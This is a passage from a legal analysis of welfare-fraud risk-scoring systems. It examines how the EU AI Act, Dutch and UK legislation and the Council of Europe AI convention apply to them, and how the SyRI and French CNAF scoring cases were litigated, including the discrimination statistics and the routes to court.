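The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, but the EU chose binding rules. The rules relevant here apply only to an "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

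SyRI was probably not AI under Article 3(1) of the AI Act if Dutch officials wrote its indicators, points and cut-off themselves, because the computer then only added up the points. If a computer built the "simple decision tree" from old files, SyRI probably was AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI. The State's assurance that SyRI was not self-learning would not have excluded it from the definition, under which a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to.

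The Hague court avoided this question by considering everything the SyRI legislation allowed. That approach does not work for the AI Act, which applies to the system an agency actually uses, so somebody has to find out how the agency built it. The agency itself makes the first classification.

It is also unclear whether a points table counts as AI. The Commission's definition includes expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from rules and facts supplied by specialists. A points table also contains inspectors' beliefs about fraud, so a claimant could argue that it is a very simple expert system. The agency would answer that adding up points is not inference.

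A second difficulty concerns logistic regression, a common statistical method for estimating probabilities. The invented model that multiplied a person's odds of fraud by 1.05 for each of 40 facts has this form. If $n$ is the number of facts that apply to her and $p$ is the estimated probability of fraud, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.89 + 0.049\,n$$

The guidelines place certain uses of "linear or logistic regression methods" outside the definition of an AI system. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a telecommunications program that allocates bandwidth. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that a regression used to evaluate who is eligible for benefits is still covered. That seems the better reading, because a computer derives the weights from data and the result concerns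 a person rather than a network. An agency with a regression model can still cite the guidelines in its defence, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system leaves out some systems that have done harm. DUO's hand-written score for student addresses and Australia's Robodebt, which only averaged incomes, would probably both fall outside it. An agency could also avoid the Act by replacing a trained model with hand-written rules. Those rules might be easier for residents to understand, but they could contain the same bias, and only the GDPR, human rights law and equality law would apply to them.

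### Does eligibility include suspicion?

The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The list does not mention choosing whom to investigate. A government lawyer could therefore argue that a fraud model evaluates only how suspicious someone looks, and that officials evaluate eligibility afterwards.

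The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) take a different view. One example describes a system that checks benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for investigation by a case handler, who decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission considers this system high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The draft also includes "singling them out for further inspections" among the harms that the high-risk rules should prevent.

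The example concerns new applications, whereas SyRI mostly checked people already receiving benefits, whom the draft covers less directly. According to the draft, an authority may evaluate eligibility after first granting a benefit, and effects on the "continuation" of benefits are a reason to treat flags as high-risk. Together with the word "reclaim", this makes it very likely that a model for existing recipients is covered too.

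The draft excludes tax remission from point 5(a) because it is not a benefit or service as such, so a model that only looks for unpaid tax would not fall under this entry. If a benefits model also looked for unpaid tax, its benefits part would still fall under it.

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Fraud agencies often describe selection as preparatory, but the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and both sides in the SyRI case agreed that SyRI did. The AI Act is clearer than the GDPR on this point, because a fraud-selection model can be high-risk even if an official makes every decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the parties would still have to argue over whether the selection is itself an automated decision.

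The draft is only the Commission's interpretation, and a court could reject it. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### The exception for financial fraud

Point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers credit scoring, contains an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. Welfare agencies cannot simply rely on it, because point 5(a), which covers public benefits, contains no such exception. Lawmakers could easily have added one there, as they did in point 5(b).

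The Commission's typical example of the exception is a tool that finds forged identity papers or altered bank statements. A bank could use such a tool on loan applications without making it high-risk. If a city used the same software to decide which benefit applications to investigate, point 5(a) would probably apply, because a false alarm could delay an honest person's benefit. Under the draft, an authority that assesses creditworthiness to decide on a public benefit also falls under point 5(a).

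### Is fraud scoring banned as social scoring?

The Act's ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices*. Article 5(1)(c) covers AI that evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It prohibits this only if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

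A welfare-fraud model can meet the first part of this definition fairly easily. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that personal characteristics include family situation, address and income. They also say that extra inspections on suspicion of fraud can count as unfavourable treatment, even if the person suffers no particular harm. A human assessment does not exempt the system from the ban if the AI's score still plays a sufficiently important role.

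Most arguments would therefore be about the data and the reasons for using them. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* summarises one of the Commission's examples of a banned practice, in which a welfare agency uses unrelated data to estimate the likelihood of fraud among recipients of household allowances. Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* mentions origin, skin colour and behaviour on social networks as kinds of unrelated data.

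Low water use is harder to classify. The water company recorded it for billing, which has nothing to do with social assistance, but it is evidence of whether somebody lives at an address. The Commission asks whether the data have an apparent connection with the purpose of the evaluation, and water use does. A person's education funding would be much harder to connect with a search for hidden partners. The ban could therefore cover one version of a SyRI-like system and not another, depending on the data each uses.

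The guidelines generally allow fraud scoring for a specific, legitimate purpose if legislation identifies the relevant data and ensures that any worse treatment is justified and proportionate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that fraud detection is not banned in itself. The SyRI legislation would be a poor basis for this defence because its list of data was very broad. Even so, SyRI would count as banned social scoring only if a claimant proved every part of Article 5(1)(c), starting with the use of AI.

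Article 5(1)(d) separately bans predictions that someone will commit a criminal offence when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. An agency would probably reply that it looks for past incorrect payments, many of them honest mistakes.

### Duties that would have changed the SyRI case

If a welfare-fraud model is high-risk, several of the Act's duties correspond to particular defects in SyRI.

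| Problem with SyRI | Duty under the AI Act | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Residents were not told that the government had scored them** | The agency must inform people that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them (Article 26) | A duty to tell someone about her own flag |
| **Outsiders knew very little about the model** | A public EU database must describe its purpose, data and basic logic (Article 49) | Exact weights and the cut-off |
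| **Nobody independent reviewed each project** | A public body must assess the risks to fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | Approval by an independent body |
| **The court had no evidence that the model worked** | The developer must document tests, state its accuracy and examine the training data for bias (Articles 10, 11 and 15) | Publication of the full results |
| **The analysts' method was secret** | Trained people must be able to understand the output and overrule it (Articles 14 and 26) | Disclosure of how they reach their conclusions |
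| **A flagged person could hardly defend herself** | She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were (Article 86) | An explanation where there is no decision |

The Act is weakest on independent review. For systems under point 5(a), the developer checks its own compliance without an outside inspector. The agency that uses the model writes the fundamental-rights assessment and sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for approval. A city that builds its own model could therefore certify the software and assess its effects without independent review of either beforehand. The Hague court criticised something similar in SyRI, where each agency judged whether its own files were necessary.

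Supervision afterwards is stronger. Under the Act's 2026 amendment, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the developer or agency if necessary. A national equality body could therefore see the kind of test results that the Dutch State never gave the court. The organisations that sued over SyRI would not have had this power themselves.

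The right to an explanation in Article 86 is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. But the decision must rest on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. If the Rotterdam woman is flagged and then cleared, the agency may say it never made such a decision. If the agency stops her benefit after finding an undeclared account, it may say the decision rests on the bank statement, not the flag. EU law, or national law consistent with it, can also restrict the right.

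The amendment deals with another problem from the discrimination cases, the lack of data on ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it, which could make it hard for an outside researcher to repeat the test. The article creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk, and it does not help an agency test a points table that is not AI.

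None of this decides whether a model's intrusion into private life is proportionate. The Act leaves the GDPR in force, and Article 8 still applies, so an agency could register its model, complete every assessment and still lose in court on the same ground as the Dutch State.

### December 2027, or August 2030

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI that is covered because of product-safety legislation, such as the rules on medical devices. The December 2027 date applies to welfare-fraud models because Annex III includes public benefits.

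The postponement expressly covers the rules on classification, technical requirements, and the duties of developers and users. It does not expressly cover registration or the right to an explanation, which are in other parts of the Act. In practice, those two probably cannot work any earlier, because both depend on a system being high-risk and the classification rules are postponed.

Older systems get more time. Under the revised Article 111(2), a system in use before the rules start to apply is covered only if it later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that starts using a model in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged would therefore have 32 months longer to comply than one that starts using a new model in January 2028. The amendment's preamble extends this treatment to later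 copies of the same model, so a second city might be able to adopt it in 2029 and still wait until August 2030.

It is unclear how this applies to retraining. A city that refits its model every six months could argue that refitting changes the weights but not the design. That argument is much weaker if the city also adds records from another agency or starts predicting a different kind of fraud.

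### The Dutch Partnerships Act

The Netherlands has passed its own law on combining data, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, known as the WGS. It took effect on 1 March 2025. According to Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it covers four existing partnerships:

- the Care and Safety Houses, which handle complex cases such as domestic violence and youth crime;
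- the Regional Information and Expertise Centres, which fight organised crime;
- the Financial Expertise Centre, which protects the integrity of the financial sector;
- iCOV, which reports on hidden and possibly criminal assets.

The Act does not bring back SyRI or change data sharing under other laws, such as when a city compares its own benefit files with water bills.

The law overlaps somewhat with welfare, however. Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) lists the participants in the regional centres, which include the employee insurance agency, municipalities carrying out checks under the Participation Act, and the inspectorate that once analysed SyRI's potential hits. These centres may analyse particular areas and scan public services for signs of organised crime. iCOV may also process data on people who owe the government money it may be unable to collect.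 They could include a parent who has to repay an allowance to the tax administration.

The safeguards differ considerably from those in the SyRI legislation.

| | SyRI legislation | Partnerships Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Information for the public** | No insight into the model | An accessible explanation of the patterns and indicators "or other underlying logic" |
| **Permitted algorithms** | No clear limit on the method | Only those with results that people can trace and check |
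| **Legal review** | Advice from the LSI, without an explicit statutory basis | A statutory committee that advises on new or changed processing |
| **Human check** | Analysts with an undisclosed method | A check on whether the result came about carefully, before anyone receives it |
| **Later checks** | General supervision by the data protection authority | Regular privacy audits, with copies to that authority |
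| **Longest storage** | Two years for a risk report | Normally five years |

The algorithm rule goes further than the AI Act, which accepts complex models if the agency meets its duties. A partnership could hardly defend a model whose results its own staff cannot trace. The rule is less clear for a trained model with 300 fixed variables, because staff could reproduce every score without being able to explain it. The Act also does not specify whether an outsider must be able to check the result.

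The committee only partly answers the Hague court's criticism of the LSI. It has a statutory task and must consider whether new processing is lawful, but the participants set it up themselves and its advice does not bind them. A decree can later set detailed rules on its membership, and its independence depends largely on those rules.

Opponents called the bill "Super SyRI" because it would allow far more data to be combined, for more purposes and with private companies taking part. The Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht argues in *What does the Data Processing by Partnerships Act mean for involved organisations?* that iCOV's task of supervising the proper functioning of the market is so broad that it could, in essence, allow monitoring of almost everyone. It also objects that the government can create new partnerships by decree, without another Act of Parliament.

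The government answered that the Act sets strict conditions for partnerships that already existed and keeps information from being fragmented. ICTRecht reports that the government also used the implementing decree to respond to criticism of vague purposes and new partnerships. The nickname seems to fit the Act's reach, but it fits the safeguards less well, since SyRI never had several of them. It remains uncertain whether those safeguards are strong enough, because the legislature's choice of safeguards does not bind a judge who later applies Article 8.

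### Britain's 2025 fraud Act and the Council of Europe's convention

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 mainly expands the government's powers to find and recover incorrect payments. It allows the Department for Work and Pensions to require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the legal limit. Banks may not pass on details of what people buy, and an independent person reviews how the department uses the power. This partly addresses the SyRI court's concern about independent review, but only for this kind of data matching. The Act does not specify how much the department must reveal about its machine-learning models or when a selection becomes an automated decision. In October 2026, the department told Parliament that it expects the Act and other measures, including extra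 staff, case reviews and debt recovery, to save a gross £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31.

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers public authorities' use of AI and requires states that join it to assess risks to human rights, document important systems and provide effective remedies. People should receive enough information to contest decisions that AI made or "substantially informed". That test would suit a fraud investigation better than the GDPR's requirement of a solely automated decision. But the convention leaves states considerable freedom in how they meet these duties, defines AI much as the EU does, and gives individuals no new right to complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The court could still use the convention to interpret Article 8, as it has done with other Council of Europe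 texts. This might eventually help a claimant establish that a state must explain its fraud model, although the convention does not specify how much of the model the state would have to disclose.

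## Who can challenge a risk-scoring system in court, and what can they win?

An organisation can often get a European judge to examine a whole scoring system without presenting anyone it harmed. A person who loses a benefit can win her money back, but the judge will mostly look at the evidence against her, not at the software that selected her file. Claimants therefore have to decide early whether they want to stop a system or undo what it did to one person.

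| Route | What the claimant challenges | What a win can bring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisation against a statute** | The rules that permit the scoring | The rules lose their effect | Many systems have no statute of their own |
| **Organisation against an agency's use of a model** | The agency's decision or practice | A ban, or an order to withdraw the decision | The agency may replace the model before the ruling |
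| **Individual against a benefit decision** | A refusal, a cut or a demand for repayment | Her benefit or her money | Someone whom investigators cleared has no decision to appeal |
| **Complaint to a data protection authority** | The use of personal data | An inspection of the model, a ban or a fine | The authority decides how far to go |

### Who could sue over SyRI

The Hague District Court first had to decide which of the seven claimants it could hear (paragraphs 6.9–6.18). Section 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation or association sue to protect the similar interests of other people if its articles commit it to those interests. Four claimants qualified: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, a civil rights platform, Privacy First, and an organisation that defends the privacy of psychotherapists' clients. None had to show that SyRI had flagged one of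 its members.

The National Client Participation Council fit this rule less easily, although it was closer to benefit recipients than any of the four. The SUWI Act itself created the council, whose job is to consult the minister and the benefit agencies about policy. The other two claimants were writers who sued in their own names. Dutch law requires such claimants to have a sufficient personal interest. In describing the two, the court gave their professions but did not connect either of them to a SyRI project.

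That requirement would be a serious obstacle if only individuals could bring these cases. Nobody told residents that the government had run their records through SyRI, so a resident of Bloemhof could hardly have proved that it had used theirs. The organisations avoided this problem by challenging the legislation on everyone's behalf.

Their win was narrow in practical terms. The court set aside the SyRI legislation but refused their requests about the two risk models and the tax administration's other data exchanges. Nobody received money, because the rules governing the case did not allow an organisation to claim damages for a group.

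The Netherlands changed those rules for actions brought from 2020 onwards. An organisation can now claim damages for a whole group, and members who live in the Netherlands are included unless they opt out. It is less clear whether organisations can bring such claims for breaches of the GDPR. Article 80 of the regulation lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to claim compensation for them. It also lets member states allow such organisations to act without authorisation, but that part does not mention compensation. In 2025 the Rotterdam District Court, hearing a class action against Amazon, asked the EU's Court of Justice how the Dutch system fits with Article 80.

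The answer matters less to an organisation that wants only a declaration or a ban. In a 2022 case against Meta, the EU court had already accepted that a consumer association may sue over data protection breaches without a mandate from any particular person.

### A model with no statute behind it

When the French family-benefits case began, the challengers had no equivalent of the SyRI legislation to attack. The national benefits fund (CNAF) had introduced risk scoring in the 2010s to help local funds choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, asked for the source code in 2022, and the CNAF refused. France's commission on access to administrative documents advised that the CNAF had to release only superseded versions. In March 2023 the group received parts of the 2010 and 2014 versions, without the variables still in use.

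In July 2024, fifteen organisations asked the CNAF's director to repeal the decision to use the model, which they had inferred from the agency's own publications. He did not answer within two months, which French law treats as a refusal, and this gave them a decision to challenge. On 15 October 2024 they asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the refusal. La Quadrature du Net's *Requête introductive d'instance*, the application that opened the case, argues that the Conseil d'État is the court of first and last instance, so neither side would be able to appeal within France.

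This method could work against many agencies, because nearly every system starts with a decision to use it. Dutch organisations can instead ask a civil court to prohibit an unlawful practice, as Amnesty and others did over ethnic profiling at the border. Claimants in both countries can also point to the lack of a specific statute. The French organisations argue that the scoring has no legal basis, though they rank this well below their main points.

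La Quadrature du Net has since started a second case that combines the two kinds of challenge. Several thousand checks a year begin with a police request to a family-benefits fund (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). Fund inspectors may also note the number plates outside a woman's home and ask the police who owns the cars, to find out whether she lives alone. The group is challenging the protocols for these exchanges and, separately, the legislation that allows them. French claimants can ask for a constitutional review of a statute, which Dutch judges are not allowed to carry out.

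### How the French score works

Every month the CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores from the data of more than 32 million people, including children. Each score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a check would uncover an overpayment. For the model it developed in 2018, the agency examined 4,360 variables and kept 41. It designed the model to predict overpayments of at least €600 over six months, whether or not anyone had cheated.

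The agency builds its models from an annual survey in which inspectors examine 10,500 randomly chosen files. This is much better than training on old investigations, because the files do not reflect inspectors' earlier suspicions about particular groups. But honest mistakes still count as positive cases alongside fraud.

The claimants argue that the agency is looking for overpayments rather than fighting fraud, and that this is a weaker reason to intrude on private life. CNAF has publicly defended the new model as a way to correct errors, limit overpayments and identify money that the funds owe to recipients. The claimants answer, correctly, that the 2018 model was built to find only overpayments, so underpayments come to light as a side effect. But a public agency has a legitimate interest in recovering money paid by mistake, and the claimants' argument affects how much weight that interest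 deserves more than whether it exists.

They also object to some variables in the earlier versions, such as how many days a recipient had logged in to the website and how many emails she had sent in the previous 18 months. These variables may well predict overpayments, but it is hard to explain why they would.

### Single mothers in the agency's own figures

The main claims are that the scoring is disproportionate, breaches Article 22 of the GDPR and discriminates indirectly. The organisations also claim direct discrimination, including sex discrimination against single mothers.

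Their best evidence comes from the CNAF. In October 2025 its statistics department gave the agency's ethics committee a study of the people whom the models select. Some of the claimants sit on that committee. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' reply of December 2025, gives these figures for the 2018 model:

| Household | Share of all recipient households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks in 2024 |
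|---|---|---|---|
| **Single parent** | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| **Single mother** | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| **Single father** | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| **On minimum income** | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| **One adult, foreign national** | 8% | 21% | 23% |

Single mothers made up 14% of households and 45% of checks, so a single mother was about five times as likely as any other household to undergo a score-based check:

$$\frac{0.45/0.14}{0.55/0.86}\approx 5$$

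The direct discrimination claim relies on EU case law that treats a criterion as directly discriminatory if it is inseparable from a protected characteristic. The 2014 version raised the scores of people who had recently been widowed, divorced or separated, and of households with older children. The claimants say women head about 95% of the single-parent households that receive these benefits, compared with 80% in the general population, and that the agency therefore knows it is selecting women.

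The table does not support this claim well. Single fathers were also heavily over-represented, making up 1% of households but 5% of checks. Because the percentages are rounded, their share of checks could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 times their share of households, but there is no sign that the agency checks single mothers more readily than single fathers. A criterion that also applies to thousands of men is not inseparable from being a woman. Indirect sex discrimination describes the problem better, because a neutral factor mostly affects women. French law also protects family situation, which gives the claimants a direct claim that does not depend on sex.

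The agency replied that it needs facts about family situation to calculate benefits. The claimants answered that using these facts to calculate a benefit treats nobody worse, but using them to raise a score does. The claimants' argument is stronger, because an agency's need to know about a divorce to pay the right amount does not explain why the divorce should make a check more likely.

The agency's stronger defence is that overpayments are more common in some groups. It says its targeting reaches low-income households more than well-off ones "by construction", though it selects households with no income less often. It argues that random checks would only distribute the burden differently. The claimants reply that poorer people make more mistakes because the rules for their benefits are more complicated, and that the State cannot use the complexity of its own rules to justify checking poorer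 people more.

The CNAF has 10,500 randomly selected files, data that few agencies have, and should be able to produce much better evidence than it has. If 14% of the files (about 1,470) belong to single mothers, and one in ten of those contained a large overpayment, the agency could estimate the rate of large overpayments among single mothers to within about 1.5 percentage points. It could then show how far the difference in overpayments explains the difference in checks.

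France's ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, told the Conseil d'État in October 2025 that the agency had not provided enough information to show that the extra checks were necessary and appropriate. Her opinion does not bind the court, but it supports the claimants' argument that the agency has not justified the difference in targeting. Her office's general report, *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), describes the justification for such differences as approximate.

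### Is the score itself a decision?

The claimants say that the automated decision is the calculation of the score, not the opening of a check, relying on the SCHUFA judgment. The CNAF produced a table of how many people the funds had checked within 12 months of a score:

| Score | Checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| **0.6 to 0.7** | 28% |
| **0.7 to 0.8** | 54% |
| **0.8 to 0.9** | 60% |
| **0.9 to 1** | 63% |

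The agency argues that the score does not decide anything by itself, because 37% of people in the highest band were not checked. The claimants respond that the share of people checked rises with every band. They also object that the table mixes different types of checks and combines local funds with different thresholds, which are both good reasons not to put much weight on it.

A passage from the ethics committee's minutes of November 2025, quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, is more damaging to the agency. Inspectors receive lists of files in descending order of score, and according to the minutes, the funds check almost all of the top 1%. Inspectors do not see the scores, but they can infer from the order which files scored highest.

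The agency also argued that a check has no significant effect because it only requires people to answer an inspector's questions. The ombudsperson rejected this argument. An inspector may visit the home and question the neighbours, and the claimants cite an account of an inspector who counted the toothbrushes in the bathroom.

If the score is a decision, the agency could be left without an exception under French law. The French data protection act permits automated "individual administrative decisions" under certain conditions, but a score is probably not an administrative decision in French law, because it has no signature or named author and nobody notifies the recipient of it. The claimants argue that it is still a decision in EU law, so the EU prohibition applies and the French exception does not. If this argument succeeded, it would also create difficulties for other French agencies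 that use scores in the same way. Parliament could resolve the problem by writing a new exception with proper safeguards.

### Proof while the model is secret

When the case began, the organisations were challenging the 2018 model with evidence from earlier models. The agency argued that it was entitled to keep the current code secret and that the organisations had not proved their case about it. If a court accepted both arguments, a secret model would be almost impossible to challenge.

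French procedure can help claimants who lack access to the evidence, in a way that the Dutch court did not use. A judge may not require a claimant to prove facts that only the administration can know. If the claims are serious and the file does not refute them, the judge can order the administration to produce documents. If it refuses, the judge can treat the claims as established, under case law that goes back to 1954. The claimants asked the Conseil d'État to use this procedure to obtain the code and the weight of every variable.

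The Hague court could give the State the benefit of the doubt about deep learning and still rule against the legislation, because the claimants challenged the rules themselves, which required no transparency. If a case instead challenges one agency's model, giving the agency the same benefit of the doubt may leave the judge with nothing to rule on.

Discrimination law gives the claimants another way to shift the burden of proof. The agency objected that this works only for identifiable victims, but the EU court has allowed organisations to rely on the rule without an identifiable victim, for example in *Feryn* (2008), where a Belgian employer had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. The ombudsperson agreed that the claimants had shown enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, and that nobody could expect them to produce data on the exact model in use.

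### The agency replaces the model

On 15 January 2026 the CNAF published the code of a new model, which the funds began to use that month. Five days later it filed a brief that still defended keeping the current code secret. According to the claimants, the brief did not mention the publication.

The new version combines two calculations, one for months in which the State filled in recipients' income in advance and one for months in which it did not. The agency published the odds ratio of every variable, which is the number by which a fact multiplies the odds of an overpayment. Anyone can now see how facts add up. In the calculation for months without pre-filled income, the ratio is 1.9 if child support may be payable, 1.5 for a child over 19, and 2.7 for an in-work benefit of more than €250 a month. Suppose a household with none of these features has a 3% risk, which is odds of about 0.031.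 With all three, the odds become

$$0.031 \times 1.9 \times 1.5 \times 2.7 \approx 0.24$$

or a risk of about 19%. A household that earns twice the minimum wage has its odds halved. The model does not need a variable called "single mother" to give many single mothers high scores.

The claimants treat any odds ratio above 1 for a protected characteristic as direct discrimination. That test is too simple, because the ratio depends on which category the statistician chose as the reference. If the agency made the highest in-work benefit the reference category, that category's ratio would become 1 and the ratio for people without the benefit would be about 0.37, but every score would stay the same. The court would do better to ask how much a person's score changes when only the protected characteristic changes.

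The change of model caused the claimants a more urgent problem. They had spent 15 months attacking the 2018 model, and the agency could now argue that the case was moot. In response, they asked for the old model's code, since that version had been superseded. They also pointed out that the October 2025 study covered both models and found nearly all the same groups over-represented in the new one. Finally, they asked the court to repeal the decision from 1 January 2026 if it rejected all their other requests.

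That request relies on a 2021 ruling in which the Conseil d'État held that it can repeal a regulation that has become unlawful since its adoption. The claimants may not need this fallback. Since 2019 the court has judged refusals to repeal a regulation by the rules in force on the day of its own ruling, which should make it easier to consider what the agency is doing now. It also helps that the claimants challenged the decision to score recipients, which the funds still do, rather than the use of a particular set of variables.

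An agency could retrain a model every few months, so that a lawsuit would always concern an old version. SyRI's claimants did not have this problem because they challenged the statute, which a new risk model would have left unchanged. Organisations that challenge a practice are therefore wise to define it broadly, but a broad claim gives the agency more room to argue that some version of the model would be lawful.

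### Waiting for the Conseil d'État

Ten more organisations joined the case, including three trade unions, AlgorithmWatch and the European Network Against Racism (ENAR). ENAR announced this on 20 January 2026 in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) and called them new plaintiffs. In the court papers they are interveners, who had filed a supporting brief two months before the announcement. ENAR wrote that the written phase would close at the end of January and that the coalition expected a hearing in the spring. No ruling or referral to the EU court seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

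The coalition wants such a reference because the answer would guide courts in every member state. A lawyer at La Quadrature du Net argued that the variety of organisations involved showed the need for one, but that is not a legal reason to refer. A court of last instance must refer a question if it needs the answer to decide the case and EU law does not already make the answer clear.

In December 2025 the claimants proposed questions about the burden of proof, to be used only if the judges had doubts. One was whether an organisation that represents no direct victim could rely on the shifted burden in a case under the 1979 directive on equal treatment of men and women in social security. The court may not need the answer, because much of what the CNAF pays seems to fall outside that directive. It would be more useful to other countries to ask whether, under Article 22, a score is a decision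 if it determines the order in which inspectors open files.

If the organisations win, the court can annul the refusal and order the agency to repeal its decision, though it could also delay when its ruling takes effect. The agency would then have to change its selection method. The minutes of the same ethics committee record a warning that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid (CNAF, 2025). The organisations have not asked the court to reopen past checks.

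### The people already selected

Suppose the funds check 1,000 single mothers because of their scores and find overpayments in 300 of the files. Those 300 can appeal against the demand for repayment, but the overpayments are real. The other 700 have a stronger complaint about the selection, since they were investigated and no overpayment was found, but they have less access to a judge because they have no benefit decision to appeal.

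The 300 would have to argue that the evidence that followed should be excluded because their selection was unlawful. Dutch administrative judges seldom accept this argument. They exclude unlawfully obtained evidence only if the authorities' conduct was so improper that using the evidence would be unacceptable in any circumstances. The Central Appeals Tribunal has disregarded what officials found on home visits made without valid consent or a reasonable ground for suspicion, because such a visit breaches Article 8. In those cases the visit itself produced the evidence, whereas a risk score only leads an official to open a file. The evidence then comes from a bank statement or, as in the Delft water-bill case, from what the woman herself said.

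The Dutch Supreme Court came closest to answering this question in December 2021, in an income tax dispute. It held that an inspector may generally correct a tax return regardless of why it was selected for checking. An exception can apply if the selection violated a fundamental right, for instance because it was based on origin, sexual orientation or religion.

The ruling concerns tax, but a benefits judge could easily adopt the same distinction. Discriminatory selection would then be a much more useful argument for an individual than the defects for which SyRI was struck down. If the Rotterdam woman had an undeclared account, the secrecy of the risk model or the lack of independent review would probably not persuade a judge to let her keep the money. She would have a better chance if the model had added points for her ethnic background and she would not have been on the list without them.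 It is less clear how the distinction applies to indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court's examples are all characteristics that an official might use openly, and the court did not say what should happen when selecting people by postcode or divorce has a similar effect.

Such a claimant still has to find out why the agency chose her. Under Dutch law she can ask a public body for her personal data and appeal to an administrative court if it refuses, even if it never made a decision about her benefit. The 700 people with nothing to appeal can therefore go to court, but only over access to their data. A successful group case can also help individuals, because they may later be able to use the documents the agency produced for it in their own cases. The French code and the October 2025 study could help single mothers more than the annulment does.

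The GDPR also allows claims for compensation. The EU court held in 2023 that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. For the 700, the damage might be distress, or fear of losing a benefit during the check. A few hundred euros each would rarely justify the cost of separate lawsuits, so the question from Rotterdam about class actions matters for welfare cases too.

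### Complaints to a data protection authority

Someone who suspects that a system has flagged her can complain to the data protection authority free of charge and without a lawyer. The authority can demand to see a model that the agency will not show to anyone else, and can prohibit the agency from using it. The Austrian authority prohibited the employment service's AMAS model before advisers had to use it, though years of litigation followed. In the Netherlands, the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021, partly for the discriminatory use of nationality in checks on childcare benefits. None of the fine went to the parents, who had already been in serious trouble for years.

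A data protection authority cannot set aside a statute, so a complaint to one would not have achieved what the SyRI claimants did. The authority may also do little, as when the commissioner in Hesse took no action on OQ's complaint about SCHUFA. OQ could challenge that in court, and the EU court held in the related cases that judges must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. But it ruled in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach need not always impose a fine or another measure.

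French claimants had a further reason to go straight to court, because a complaint to the French authority, the CNIL, would have meant asking it to condemn something it had once approved. In 2010 the CNIL authorised the CNAF to use scoring to fight fraud. The organisations argue, perhaps rightly, that this approval lost its legal force when the GDPR abolished the need for it, and that the system has changed a good deal since then.
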